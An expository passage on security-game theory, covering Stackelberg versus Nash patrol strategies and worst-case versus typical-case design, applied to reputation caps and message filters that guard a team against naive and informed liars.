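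Assuming that adversaries already know the defences may seem simplest if they will learn them anyway. Planners of airport patrols often make this assumption, reasoning that attackers can watch the patrols before they strike. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that this reasoning holds only if attackers observe the defender's actions over time before acting, and that earlier work had questioned whether they do.

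Uncertainty about whether the attacker knows the defences doesn't always matter. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that in many patrol games the best strategy against an attacker who has watched the patrols is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't. The proof assumes that a patrol able to cover several targets can also cover only some of them, and that the attacker strikes one target. When attackers could strike several targets at once, the two strategies often differed.

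This result is little help with message filters. A liar can send many false messages, which is more like striking several targets than one. Also, even the attacker who hasn't watched the patrols knows that they exist and reasons correctly about where they are likely to be. A naive adversary doesn't know about the defences or reason about them, so the designer still has to consider how common such adversaries are.

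Designing for the worst case can sacrifice performance to guard against attacks that never happen. If no informed liar appears, a team with equal weights has ten times the error of one with uncapped reputation scores. A cautious design may also provide no better protection. In Mitchell and colleagues' map task, honest teams covered much less ground with the median filter than with the cross-check, and the filter was no better at protecting teams from informed liars.

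How much each case should count depends largely on whether the designer can change the defence in time. Compared with the capped scheme, uncapped reputation reduces the loss by 0.3 in every round in which a naive liar attacks and increases it by 2 in every round in which an informed one does. If the designer can add the cap after a single betrayal, leaving it off at first is better overall as long as naive liars attack in at least seven rounds before then. If the designer needs ten rounds to notice and respond, and the informed liar can keep its weight that long, naive liars would have to attack in at least 67 rounds. If one betrayal can release an unrecoverable payment, the cap has to be there from the start.
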